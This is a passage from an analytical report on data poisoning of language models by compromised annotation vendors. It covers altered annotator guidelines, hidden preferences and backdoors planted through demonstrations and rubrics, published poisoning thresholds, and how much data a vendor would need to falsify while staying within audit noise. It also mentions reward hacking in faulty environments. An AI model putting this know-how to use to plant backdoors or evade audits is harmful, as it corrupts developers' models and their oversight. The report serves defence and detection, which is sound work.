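9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarises Politico's comparison of two versions of Apple's guidelines, used by about 200 annotators at the contractor TransPerfect in Barcelona. According to Politico, the March 2025 version removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism" and added diversity policies, vaccines, elections and several territorial conflicts to a list of sensitive topics. Apple denied changing its policy but did not deny the specific edits. TransPerfect also rejected the report, saying that it had received more than 70 updates over the previous year and that none of them changed any policy.

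A change to instructions that looks purely administrative can also affect the labels. GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, used to tell people who rated answers by Google's Gemini to skip tasks if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. Android Authority, relaying a TechCrunch report, says new rules told them not to skip prompts that required specialised knowledge. People who cannot check the content may give more weight to a confident style, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data. A GlobalLogic rater said that guidelines sometimes changed too quickly to be enforced consistently, according to a Guardian report quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025).

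Outsiders may also be able to reach the documents. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs, which anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider's reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google, and some of the files were editable. An intruder who could edit a manual in use could influence honest annotators without changing any labels directly. The reporting doesn't establish that outsiders could edit the instruction manuals or that anyone tried.

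### Telling a hostile shift from an ordinary one

Even people who have both versions of a document can disagree about why it was revised. Politico presented Apple's revision as politically significant, while AppleInsider argued that Politico had turned a routine update into a political conspiracy. A client that notices a shift in its labels has less information, because it may not know which rule changed or who changed it. With more than 70 updates a year, or more than one a week, a shift will often follow a legitimate change.

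Comparing the vendor's labels with outside labels can also miss the shift. In the invented order, outside annotators who split evenly on the ambiguous items would match the vendor's labels half of the time both before and after the training. Only the direction of the mismatches would change, with the vendor's annotators choosing the cautious answer in 50% of them before the training and 80% after. A client should therefore record which way the labels differ as well as how often, but to detect this shift it would first have to think of measuring caution.

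A client that finds such a lean still cannot tell why it arose. An honest trainer may have read the instructions that way, or a team may have drifted towards the view of its most experienced member. A lean that favours one politician over a comparable rival is harder to explain by a general rule. The client can test for this by making two versions of an item that differ only in the politician's name and sending them to different annotators. A difference in their answers would be a reason to ask what the annotators were taught, but it would not prove sabotage, because their own political opinions could also produce it.

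### Reducing the vendor's room for interpretation

The client's most direct remedy is to settle more of the disputed cases itself. If its own examples resolve half of the ambiguous items in the invented order, the same training can change only 3% of the labels instead of 6%. The examples should vary in wording and subject, because annotators may otherwise copy their accidental features. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each annotator a different random sample from a growing, diverse pool. They also recommend checking the data for patterns from the instructions while the work is under way. Röttger and colleagues warn that some gaps in guidelines are inevitable.

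Clients should keep every version of the instructions on their own systems, with dates and reasons for changes, and have annotators open them there. If each label also carries a version number, the client can compare labels from before and after an update. This protects against altered copies and makes written changes traceable, but it doesn't record what a team lead says aloud. A shared log of questions and answers would capture some of this, if annotators use it. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* advises clients to document how doubts were resolved as well as the instructions themselves, but acknowledges that companies may resist the extra work or regard the details as trade secrets.

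Client staff can also attend calibration sessions and correct misleading rules. This gives limited protection, because the vendor knows when they are present and can give annotators different advice later. Unannounced visits and recordings would help somewhat. If annotators work in another language, the client also needs its own interpreter, because the vendor may introduce a misleading rule in translation.

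Interviewing annotators is probably the best check on what happens outside those sessions, because a vendor cannot teach people a rule without telling them something. If 30% of annotators have learned a special rule and all of them would report it if asked, there is a 97% chance that a random sample of ten will include at least one of them. If only 5% have learned it, the chance is 40%. The client should choose the interviewees itself and speak to them without the vendor present. It should also protect them from retaliation, since people who fear losing their work may repeat the vendor's official version.

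Questions to annotators should be about particular cases. An annotator who believes that a rule came from the client has no reason to call it suspicious, but can say which answer to prefer in the painkiller example and who taught them that. Annotators selected through a biased entrance test may have no special rule to report. The client would then need to see the test and the results of rejected applicants, or set the test and choose the annotators itself.

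## Prompts, demonstrations and grading rubrics written by the vendor

A compromised vendor can use training and instructions to influence how annotators choose between existing answers. In many orders, the vendor's workers also write the prompts, the answers or the scoring rules, which gives the vendor much more control over what the model learns.

An annotator who compares two answers can only push the model towards one of them, so no label can teach a behaviour that neither answer contains. The attacker also has to wait for a suitable prompt. Suppose the attacker wants the model to behave differently whenever a certain product name appears, and the name appears in one of every 10,000 prompts from real users. An order of 40,000 comparisons built from such prompts will include the name about four times, so the attacker has only about four useful labels. Someone who writes demonstrations can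 produce many examples with the signal, such as the product name, in the prompt and the behaviour in the answer. A backdoor needs these examples, along with ordinary ones that teach the model to behave normally when the signal is absent, which the vendor can also supply and do excellent work on.

A vendor that writes the prompts also decides which situations the model is trained on. It could deliver 5,000 good demonstrations about personal finance, none of which involves a complaint against one particular bank. A reviewer who reads all 5,000 will find nothing wrong. The model may still handle such complaints well because of what it learned from other data, so leaving subjects out is probably a weak form of poisoning.

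Demonstrations are also harder to check than labels. A client can have an outside annotator relabel a comparison and see whether the two labels match. But two honest writers will almost never produce the same answer to a prompt, so a difference between their answers is little evidence of tampering.

### A hidden preference in harmless-looking answers

In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026, later revised), Draganov and colleagues tested whether a developer could find a hidden preference by inspecting demonstrations. They had a language model write new, short answers for a public set of 52,000 examples. The answers carried a preference for Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom without openly mentioning it. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the model answered "A software intermediary." The researchers then trained four main models on these answers: GPT-4.1,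 GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked each model 50 variants of a question about its favourite thing of some kind. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target. After training on poisoned answers, GPT-4.1 named it 33% to 80% of the time, depending on the target.

The researchers tried eleven data-level defences, including a baseline that removed a random tenth of the examples. Filters based on unusual words and on review by an AI model caught every example in an older backdoor dataset that used a conspicuous made-up word. But they flagged no more than 6% of the examples poisoned with the hidden preference, roughly the same share as in clean data, even when the researchers told the AI reviewer how the attack worked and what it favoured. Having another model reword every answer helped more, cutting GPT-4.1's rate from 33% to 8% for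 Stalin, but only from 80% to 60% for Reagan and from 50% to 44% for the United Kingdom.

Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoor version, in which the model favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Half of its 50,000 training examples were poisoned. Neither AI review nor rewording removed the backdoor. It worked much less well when the researchers swapped the two subjects.

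They then audited the trained models by asking them directly about their favourites and loyalties, having them continue a prepared opening on the same themes, and running Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to question another. The table gives the ranges across the models they tested.

| Audit | Hidden preference | Backdoor | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions: share of audits that found something wrong | 100% | 0–80% | 30% and 10% |
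| Prepared openings: share of audits that found something wrong | 60–100% | 10–50% | 40% |
| Petri: score for "needs attention", out of 10 | 6.2–7.8 | 6.2–7.8 | 6.4 |

Direct questions worked well against the plain version, though they gave a false alarm in 30% of the audits of the unpoisoned model. They also seldom revealed what the model favoured. The auditors mentioned Reagan in 40% of the GPT-4.1 audits and in none of the audits of two other models. Direct questions were unreliable against the backdoor, and no audit of it identified either subject. One Gemma-3 model served as the control for all four poisoned models, so some of these differences may come from the models rather than the poison.

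These results do not show that human writers could hide a preference in the same way. A language model wrote every poisoned answer, and the researchers suggest that other models picked up the preference because they associate the same subtle patterns of wording with the same subjects. The different writing habits of several hundred people might obscure such a pattern. In most of the experiments, every example was also poisoned. The effect depended on the percentage of poisoned answers rather than their number, since 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. A vendor that supplies a small part of a client's demonstrations would therefore be in a much weaker position than the attacker in these experiments. The effect also depended on the prompts. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, named the target more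 than half of the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended prompts.

Still, annotators who secretly use chatbots may use them to write as well as to judge. 凤凰网 reports that a retail expert's time for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half, after which she asked chatbots how to make her prompts harder and had another one make them sound less like AI. A dishonest manager could deliver a model's output as the work of the whole team. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything odd in their examples, but the examples looked harmless to the researchers themselves.

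### One criterion, many scores

Clients now also buy the means of scoring answers. A grading rubric lists what a good answer to a prompt should contain. During reinforcement learning, the client's model writes several answers to the prompt, a second AI model checks each one against the rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest version, which *CARE* (2026) uses, the score is the share of criteria that the answer meets:

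score = criteria met / all criteria

The rubric thus replaces the reward model. In other projects, some criteria count more than others. The experts who wrote the rubrics for *PRBench* (2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults.

In the following invented example, a shop owner asks which of two accounting programs to buy, and program B suits the shop better.

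| Criterion | Answer that recommends B | Answer that recommends A |
|---|---|---|
| Gives both prices correctly | Met | Met |
| Compares the features the owner asked about | Met | Met |
| Mentions a drawback of each program | Met | Met |
| Recommends the program that suits the shop | Met | Not met |
| Gives reasons for the recommendation | Met | Met |
| Score | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If somebody at the vendor changes the fourth criterion to "Recommends program A", the two scores swap. This affects training more than the 0.2 difference between the scores suggests, because *CARE* trains with GRPO, which compares a model's answers to the same prompt with one another. In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, half recommending each program, and they all tie on the other four criteria. Under the honest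 rubric, the answers that recommend B get +1 and those that recommend A get −1. The altered rubric swaps these values.

If training uses this prompt five times, the one edit reverses 80 scores. If the vendor copies the criterion into 500 similar rubrics from a template, the edit reverses 40,000 scores. An annotator would have to falsify 40,000 preference labels to alter as many records.

A reviewer would notice a criterion that names a product, but other faults are harder to see, and honest rubric writers make them too. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a medical rubric in which all three criteria restated one side of a disputed question about treatment, so an answer that argued for the other side scored zero. The paper also points out that a list of desirable features does not penalize undesirable ones. A model could therefore add an advertisement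 to every answer and keep its full score, unless a criterion prohibited advertisements.

Weights can be wrong even when every criterion is sensible. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. An AI model simulated the experts who judged what was essential, so the exact number is uncertain. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports factual errors in the expert rubrics for 3 of 45 financial questions, including a figure from the wrong quarter. By contrast, two human auditors checked the rubrics of 180 tasks for *Claw-Eval* (2026) and judged the vast majority adequate. A client that finds an occasional bad criterion should therefore expect it to be an honest mistake.

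*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* tests the effect of deliberate edits to rubrics. The rubrics are general instructions for an AI judge that compares two answers, so each one applies to a whole dataset. The researchers looked for edits that kept the judge's accuracy on a dataset the developer checks but lowered it on another that the developer does not check. In the worst case, the judge's agreement with human labels about harmlessness rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the first dataset and fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the second. The largest drop for helpfulness was 9.5 percentage points.

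The damage carried over into models trained on the judge's choices. An independent AI judge preferred these models in only 24% to 43% of comparisons with models trained under the original rubric. Letting three AI judges vote recovered at most 3.7 of the lost percentage points, presumably because all three followed the same altered rubric. Checking the rubric on a second dataset helped in three of four cases, but not in the worst one. Human reviewers who compared the rubrics without knowing which was which tended to prefer the altered ones. However, the attackers could test their edits on a small sample from the unchecked dataset. To do the same, a vendor would need some idea of where the client will use the rubric, and a vendor that also writes the prompts often has one.

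### Automatic checkers and task environments

For tasks that involve several steps, clients buy an environment in which the model can act, such as a copy of a website or a spreadsheet program. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this trade for the research institute Epoch AI, explain that each task in an environment consists of a prompt and a grader. The grader may be an AI model with a rubric or a program that tests the result. Most of the interviewees' estimates of the price of a task were between $200 and $2,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones, so a client that wants to save money may train on the same environments as its competitors.

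Specialised start-ups built many of the first environments, but Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing now sell environments alongside human data. Futurum Group's *Mercor Bets on Real-World AI Training* reports that Mercor is buying Deeptune, one of those start-ups. According to *凤凰网*, Mercor already has teams of professionals who act as the staff of an imaginary company and write a hundred or more company documents. Another team then uses the documents to write difficult tasks, ideal answers and rubrics. A client that buys the whole package gets the imaginary company, the tasks, the answers and the rubrics from one firm.

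Research on poisoning through this route is recent. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, 200 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor that disables a model's safety training, whatever the size of the dataset. A client therefore cannot rely on diluting a vendor's data with its own, although the hidden preference in *Phantom Transfer* did weaken as the poisoned percentage fell.

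A client that writes its own graders may still be vulnerable. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes an attacker who controls only the simulated world and plants a backdoor without seeing or changing the scores. The experiments involved training robots and similar systems, so they do not show that the method works on language models.

Most faulty environments have an innocent cause. Barber and Denain's interviewees were most worried about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, and one founder said that it takes "many many iterations" to prevent. A researcher complained about hastily programmed copies of websites that were too buggy to use. Auriel W, drawing on experience with reinforcement learning at Google's Gemini, warns in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* that a broken environment makes the model worse. An insider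 could pass off a deliberately faulty checker as one more bug. One such fault wouldn't prove sabotage, but several faults by the same author that all favour the same behaviour would deserve an investigation.

A grader's faults can also spread to other training data, because some developers use the attempts it accepted as demonstrations for the next model to imitate.

### Dividing and checking the vendor's writing

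The client can take back much of this control by writing the prompts itself or selecting them from its users' requests. The vendor then cannot add signals or leave out subjects. It can still give special treatment to a name that occurs in the prompts, but only as often as the name occurs. But clients often hire experts because they need new and difficult prompts. In that case, the client can at least set quotas. If it asks for 50 finance prompts about complaints against banks, spread over a list of ten banks, it can find a missing bank by counting.

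Comparing the vendor's text with a reference set from another source is a good way to expose crude triggers, such as the made-up word that the filters in *Phantom Transfer* caught. It also produces many false alarms, because every group of writers has favourite phrases. If a client compares the frequency of 100,000 phrases and 1% of them differ by chance as much as a trigger would, it has to investigate 1,000 phrases. A clean result is also weak evidence that the data contains no subtler poison. Draganov and colleagues gave one filter an unpoisoned version of the same dataset as its reference, and it still flagged only about 5% of the poisoned examples.

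Buying prompts and answers from separate firms makes it harder for a compromised vendor to link a signal in the prompt to a behaviour in the answer. If the first firm puts a strange phrase in a prompt, the second will usually write a normal answer, which teaches the model to ignore the phrase. A third firm can write the rubrics. This protection disappears if the firms share a subcontractor or if one buys another. It is also weaker when the second firm only judges finished answers, because its annotators will approve a poisoned answer that reads well.

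A client can control changes to rubrics the way software companies control changes to code. It keeps every version, as it should with instructions, sees exactly which words and weights changed, and has a second person approve each change after automatic tests. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes such a test. A rubric is used in training only after it has ranked good answers above weaker ones in the order that experts prefer, and its scores have matched human judgements on separate examples. Because the score is a sum of named criteria, the researchers can also trace a suspicious result to the criterion that caused it. The client has to choose the test answers itself, and they have to cover the subjects for which it will use the rubric, because the edits in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* passed tests on other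 subjects.

The client can also test rubrics for favouritism the same way it can test annotators, by swapping two comparable names in both the prompt and the answer and comparing the scores. Testing rubrics is cheaper because an AI model does the scoring, but the client can only test names it thinks of.

Software may also help find faults in rubrics. Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged rubrics in eight ways and trained a simple classifier on measurements such as how relevant or repetitive the criteria were. The classifier identified the type of damage correctly 75% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a leading AI model that read the rubrics. The AI model also classified only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. Because the classifier compared each damaged rubric with its original, it is better suited to checking a vendor's changes to a rubric the client already trusts than to judging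 a new one.

At least one person, and ideally more, still has to read the criteria. When three analysts reviewed two of the faulty financial rubrics in *FinAutoRubric*, two pointed out the errors and the third did not comment on the wrong values. Reading the criteria is affordable compared with the price of the tasks. In a made-up example, 2,000 tasks with 20 criteria each contain 40,000 criteria. At one minute per criterion, a reader would need about 670 hours, which would cost $67,000 at $100 an hour. The tasks themselves would cost between $400,000 and $4 million at the prices that Barber and Denain report. A client with less money can read a random sample, which will reveal a template fault that affects 500 rubrics but probably miss a single altered rubric.

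Environments need a different review, because a fault may be anywhere in thousands of lines of code. The client can have an independent expert solve some tasks without seeing the vendor's solution, then check that the grader accepts the expert's work. The client should also submit plausible wrong solutions to check that the grader rejects them, and read the attempts that earned its own model high scores.

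## How much poisoned data is needed and how much one vendor supplies

A client's chance of detecting a compromised vendor depends partly on how much data the vendor has to alter. The client has a fair chance of noticing that a tenth of the work is false, but very little chance of noticing one false record in a thousand. In published experiments on preference data, the share of poisoned data that was enough for an attack to succeed ranged from 0.3% to 50% of the training set, because the attackers had different goals and powers. For backdoors, the number of poisoned records may matter more than the percentage.

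### Published thresholds

Most experiments on preference data date from 2023 and 2024 and used models with at most 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested direct preference optimization. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) compared models and training sets of very different sizes. They studied both fine-tuning on example answers and pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

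In the table, "about" marks counts that follow from the published rates.

| Study | Model | Training data | What the attacker could change | Amount | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | 7B and 13B | 42,537 comparisons | Prompts and labels | 0.5% (212) | With the trigger, correct choices fell from about 75% to 44% |
| Rando and Tramèr, final model | 7B and 13B | The same | Prompts and labels | 5% (about 2,100) | Harmful answers when the trigger appeared |
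| Wang and colleagues (*RLHFPoison*) | 7B | 330,000 comparisons | Labels | 5% (about 16,500) | Longer answers to 73% of prompts |
| Wu and colleagues | 7B | Safety comparisons | Labels | 0.3% | Nearly 100% success in changing how chosen answers ranked |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 3B reward model, 11B language model | 349,000 or 44,000 comparisons | Whole added records | 3,500 (1%) or 2,000 (4.6%) | 18 of 24 attacks made the model promote or criticise a chosen name |
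| Pathmanathan and colleagues, with a trigger | Three 7B models | 42,537 comparisons | Prompts and labels | 0.5% (about 212) if well chosen, 4–5% if random | Harmful answers when the trigger appeared |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, without a trigger | 7B | The same | Labels | 25% if well chosen, 50% if random | More harmful answers in general |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 0.6B to 13B | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Whole documents | 250 documents | Gibberish when the trigger appeared |

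Rando and Tramèr misled the reward model with a few hundred poisoned comparisons, but the finished language model only picked up the backdoor when they poisoned ten times as many, or 5% of the data. They suggest that RLHF tolerates false labels well because honest annotators disagree so often. A poisoning rate of 3% was enough if the attack covered a single harmful topic or if the last training stage went through the data twice.

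The paper calls the higher rates "likely impractical", which is a reasonable judgement about one annotator but not about a company that supplies much of the data.

Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned models trained with direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model, using 0.5% of the data. This worked only when the attacker could choose the comparisons with the most influence on training, and only after several passes through the data. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, one model's answers scored 2.1 after two passes, compared with 2.0 when the attacker picked the same number of comparisons at random. After five passes they scored 3.4, about the same as with 4% random poisoning. The most influential comparisons also varied by model, and those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models. A vendor that doesn't know which model its client will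 train would therefore probably need to poison more than 0.5% of the data.

Wu and colleagues report the lowest rate in the table, 0.3%, but their attacker only wanted certain answers to score higher or lower than others. In many other tests, including simulated control tasks, their attacks needed 1% to 10%. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on the inner workings of reward models, cites the 0.3% and 0.5% figures one after the other, which makes them look more comparable than they are.

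Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if, after three rounds of training, at least 10% of the model's answers named the target in the intended tone and that share had been rising. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. On the smaller dataset, the model praised each of the six targets in at least 95% of its answers, but the attacker had poisoned the demonstrations as well as the reward model's data. The researchers estimate that an attacker with access to only the reward model's data would probably succeed only if the clean model already named the target in more than about 5% of its answers. A vendor that supplies both demonstrations and comparisons is therefore more dangerous than one that supplies only comparisons.

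In *RLHFPoison*, even poisoning labels at random had some effect. Wang and colleagues reversed a random selection of the labels that had favoured a shorter answer, again 5% of the dataset, and the model gave longer answers to 57% of prompts. This also raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, an increase that a client's safety tests might catch. Selecting the labels carefully raised it only to 9.9%.

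### The fewest labels an attacker must reverse

These experiments show that a certain amount of poison was enough, but less might have worked. Kusaka and colleagues calculated how many fewer labels an attacker could reverse and still produce the same reward model.

Their reward model describes each answer by a list of numbers, called features, and scores it with a weighted sum of them, using weights set by training. If the features stay fixed, the labels influence the weights only through one total per feature. Suppose, for simplicity, that the only feature is length. Reversing one label in a pair whose answers differ by 100 words changes the total as much as reversing ten labels in pairs that differ by 10 words, provided that all the changes favour the longer answer, so both attacks produce exactly the same reward model.

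A real reward model has thousands of features, and the attacker has to match the total for each of them. With 100,000 comparisons and 4,000 features, the attacker can adjust 100,000 labels to match only 4,000 totals, so many different sets of reversals lead to the same model. Finding the smallest set is a convex problem, which means that a solution is the best overall if no small change improves it, so standard software can find it. The theory allows fractional changes to labels, so a real attack has to round the result.

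The paper also gives limits on the smallest total amount of label change needed to achieve the same effect. Any planned set of label changes consists of a part that alters the feature totals and a part that has no effect on them. The attacker can drop the ineffective part if the remaining changes are possible. The smallest attack requires a total change of at least the sum of the squares of the effective changes divided by the size of the largest one, and never more than the original attack. In simulations, it also never required more than the combined size of the effective changes, which was three to four times the lower limit.

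The fewer features the reward model has relative to the number of comparisons, the more of the original attack is likely to be unnecessary. In the simulations, the method began to shrink the attack once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. Kusaka and colleagues then applied it to the *RLHFPoison* attack, starting with 5% of the labels reversed, on three language models with 3,072 to 5,120 features.

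| Comparisons in the dataset | Reduction in reversed labels | Remaining poisoning rate | Effect on answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,820 | None | 5% | Unchanged |
| 73,907 | 8–13% | 4.3–4.6% | Similar on two models, stronger on one |
| 160,800 | 20–30% | 3.5–4.0% | Weaker on all three |

On the largest dataset, part of the saving came from weakening the attack. For one model, the average increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%. The method also assumes that the attacker knows the model's features, and its guarantees are weaker when training changes those features, as it normally does. The measured savings are modest compared with the tenfold difference between the thresholds for a reward model and a finished model. Still, a client should not treat 5% as a safe limit, because it came from unoptimised attacks.

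### Percentage or absolute number

A client can protect itself by adding clean data if an attack's success depends on the percentage of data that is poisoned, but this may not help if a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough.

Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models. They trained larger models on proportionally more text but used the same numbers of poisoned documents (100, 250 or 500) at every size. One hundred documents did not produce a working backdoor, but 250 did in models of every size, although they made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker who assumed that every model needed the same percentage would have overestimated the amount needed for the largest model more than twentyfold.

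Their fine-tuning experiments used data closer to what a vendor supplies. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how often the backdoor worked. They found similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Souly and colleagues also mention earlier work in which about 100 poisoned instruction examples were enough to give chosen words a negative association.

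However, the extra clean data consisted of ordinary, harmless instructions. The number of clean refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so the experiment did not test whether adding thousands more refusals would weaken the backdoor.

Rando and Tramèr came to the opposite conclusion, that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model is trained on. Two passes over a dataset with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass over a dataset with 5%, even though the two passes included about 2,550 poisoned prompts instead of 2,130. But the second pass repeated the same prompts, so the 5% dataset still contained more distinct ones. The dataset size also never changed, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the number.

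Both results would make sense if the poison's effect depends on how much clean data contradicts it. An unusual trigger does not appear in clean data, so adding more clean data does little to make the model unlearn the backdoor. *Backdoors in RLVR* fits this explanation, because 200 poisoned examples were enough regardless of the dataset's size.

A general shift is different because nearly every clean record is evidence against it. To make longer answers win five more comparisons in every hundred, an attacker must reverse 5% of all labels, which means 16,500 false labels in a dataset of 330,000 comparisons and 50,000 in a dataset of a million. This opposing evidence could also explain why Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to randomly poison 50% of the data without a trigger but only 4% to 5% with one, and why the hidden preference in *Phantom Transfer* weakened as the percentage of poisoned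 data fell.

Many plausible attacks lie between these cases. Suppose an attacker wants the model to favour a politician who appears in 400 of a client's 40,000 comparisons, and falsifies 200 of them. Those 200 are 0.5% of the dataset but half of the comparisons that include the politician. If the client buys ten times as much data with the same mix of subjects, 200 false labels will be 5% of those comparisons. More data helps in this case, but only if it includes more comparisons with the politician.

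For a backdoor with a rare trigger, a client should therefore ask how many records an attacker could insert. For a general shift, it should ask what percentage of all records an attacker could alter. For a bias about one subject, it should ask what percentage of the records on that subject an attacker could alter.

### What a vendor would have to alter

When the percentage matters, the vendor's task depends on its share of the training set:

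share of the vendor's output to alter = poisoning rate / vendor's share of the training set

In a hypothetical example, a client trains on 1,000,000 comparisons. The table shows what share of its own output a vendor would have to falsify. The first row assumes that 250 records would be enough, as in the pretraining experiment, though nobody has established that number for preference data.

| Amount of poison | Vendor supplies 50,000 | Vendor supplies 100,000 | Vendor supplies 400,000 |
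|---|---|---|---|
| 250 records | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| 0.5% (5,000 records) | 10% | 5% | 1.25% |
| 3% (30,000 records) | 60% | 30% | 7.5% |
| 5% (50,000 records) | 100% | 50% | 12.5% |

An annotator who makes 2,000 comparisons controls 0.2% of the set, so even falsifying all of them would not reach the 0.5% threshold. Reaching 5% would take the entire output of 25 such annotators. At the largest vendor in the table, 200 annotators could supply the 400,000 comparisons, and a manager could reach 5% by altering 250 of each person's 2,000 labels. But if 250 records in total were enough, a single annotator could supply them by falsifying an eighth of their work, at least where nobody else labels the same items.

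An attack that needs more poisoned data is also easier to discover. In the earlier example of a 400-item audit, ordinary disagreement accounted for about 40 mismatches, give or take six. Suppose the client audits its largest vendor in the same way, and the outside annotators reject 90% of false labels. To poison 5% of the training set, the vendor would have to falsify 12.5% of its output, and the audit would find about 80 mismatches, which the client could hardly miss. To poison 0.5%, the vendor would have to falsify only 1.25% of its output, and the audit would find about 44 mismatches, which is within the normal range.

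Published datasets vary greatly in size. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model in 2022 on about 33,000 prompts, each with several ranked answers. Meta reported more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. NVIDIA's 2025 order contained 40,476 comparisons. A poisoning rate of 0.5% would be about 7,000 comparisons in Meta's dataset and about 200 in NVIDIA's.

An ordinary annotator in NVIDIA's order could not have supplied even 200 poisoned examples, because more than 6,400 people made the roughly 121,000 judgements that NVIDIA kept, or about 19 each. But only two vendors managed all those people, so one of them must have supplied at least half the data. That vendor would have needed to alter at most 1% of its comparisons to poison 0.5% of the full dataset, or 10% to poison 5%.

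### How far the thresholds apply to a client today

The experiments with known model sizes stop at 13 billion parameters, so applying their thresholds to the largest current models involves some guesswork. There is little sign that size offers protection. Rando and Tramèr found the same 5% threshold for both model sizes they tested. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for poisoned preference data, tested 22 widely used models in eight scenarios and found that those with more parameters were not always more resistant. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier study in which larger models were more susceptible.

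A client's quality checks could raise the share of poisoned data an attack needs. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked for malicious labels. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang and colleagues tried a simple filter that removed the 5% of records the reward model fitted worst. With the filter, the share of prompts with longer answers fell from 73% to 65%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. The published poisoning rates are also shares of the labels used in training, so majority voting makes them harder for an annotator to reach. It is much less of an obstacle for a vendor that assigns the tasks or merges the votes.

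Later training can weaken a backdoor too. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, one backdoor slowly faded, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. A vendor's data usually arrives after pretraining, so there is less training left to remove a backdoor. If the client later collects new comparisons of its latest model's answers, honest annotators may also penalise behaviour that an earlier batch introduced, but only if they see it, and a backdoor's behaviour would mostly not appear in those answers.

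Many developers also use AI models to judge answers, which reduces the vendor's share of the data. If the client in the example adds 4,000,000 comparisons judged by an AI model, the largest vendor's share falls from 40% to 8%. An attack that needs 5% of the data would then require the vendor to falsify 62.5% of its output, and one that needs 0.5% would require 6.25%. But the added data may not protect against a backdoor that needs only a fixed number of records. If the AI judge was trained on the vendor's data, the added data could even increase the harm, because the judge might repeat the same bias in millions of new labels.

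Outsiders can seldom calculate a vendor's real share of a client's training data. The client knows what it ordered, but two of its vendors may use the same subcontractor, and filtering can change the proportions before training. The client should therefore calculate shares from the records it trained on and, where it can, trace those records to the firm that employed the annotators.

A vendor can also supply all of one kind of data even if its overall share is small. In NVIDIA's larger order, Translated managed all the annotators for languages other than English, so all the comparisons in those languages came from annotators it managed. To bias the model in one of those languages, it would not have had to outweigh any other vendor's labels in that order.

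## Human evaluations and red-team findings from the vendor

A client that worries about poisoned data will want to test the finished model, but it may buy those tests from the vendor that supplied the data. Vendors sell two kinds of test. In a human evaluation, annotators compare the new model's answers with those of an older model or a competitor, and the client uses how often the new model wins to decide which version to release. In red-teaming, people try to make the model do something dangerous, such as explain how to build a weapon, and report what worked.

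If the vendor is compromised, the people who caused a fault may also decide whether to report it to the client. A clean evaluation from that vendor is then no better evidence than the vendor's own agreement scores, though one from an independent firm could reassure the client.

An honest vendor's evaluation can also miss a fault that the vendor's own annotator training caused. In the hypothetical order where training led annotators to choose the cautious answer on 80% of ambiguous items, an evaluation panel with the same training would favor a model that learned caution from those labels. If a fifth of the evaluation prompts are ambiguous, and the new model is more cautious on all of them but no better on the rest, this panel would give it a win rate of 56%, compared with 50% from people who lean neither way.

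### What a few altered comparisons do to a score

Developers often convert win rates into Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess. It is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. If the new model leads the old one by d points, then

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

and therefore

d = 400 × log10(win rate / loss rate)

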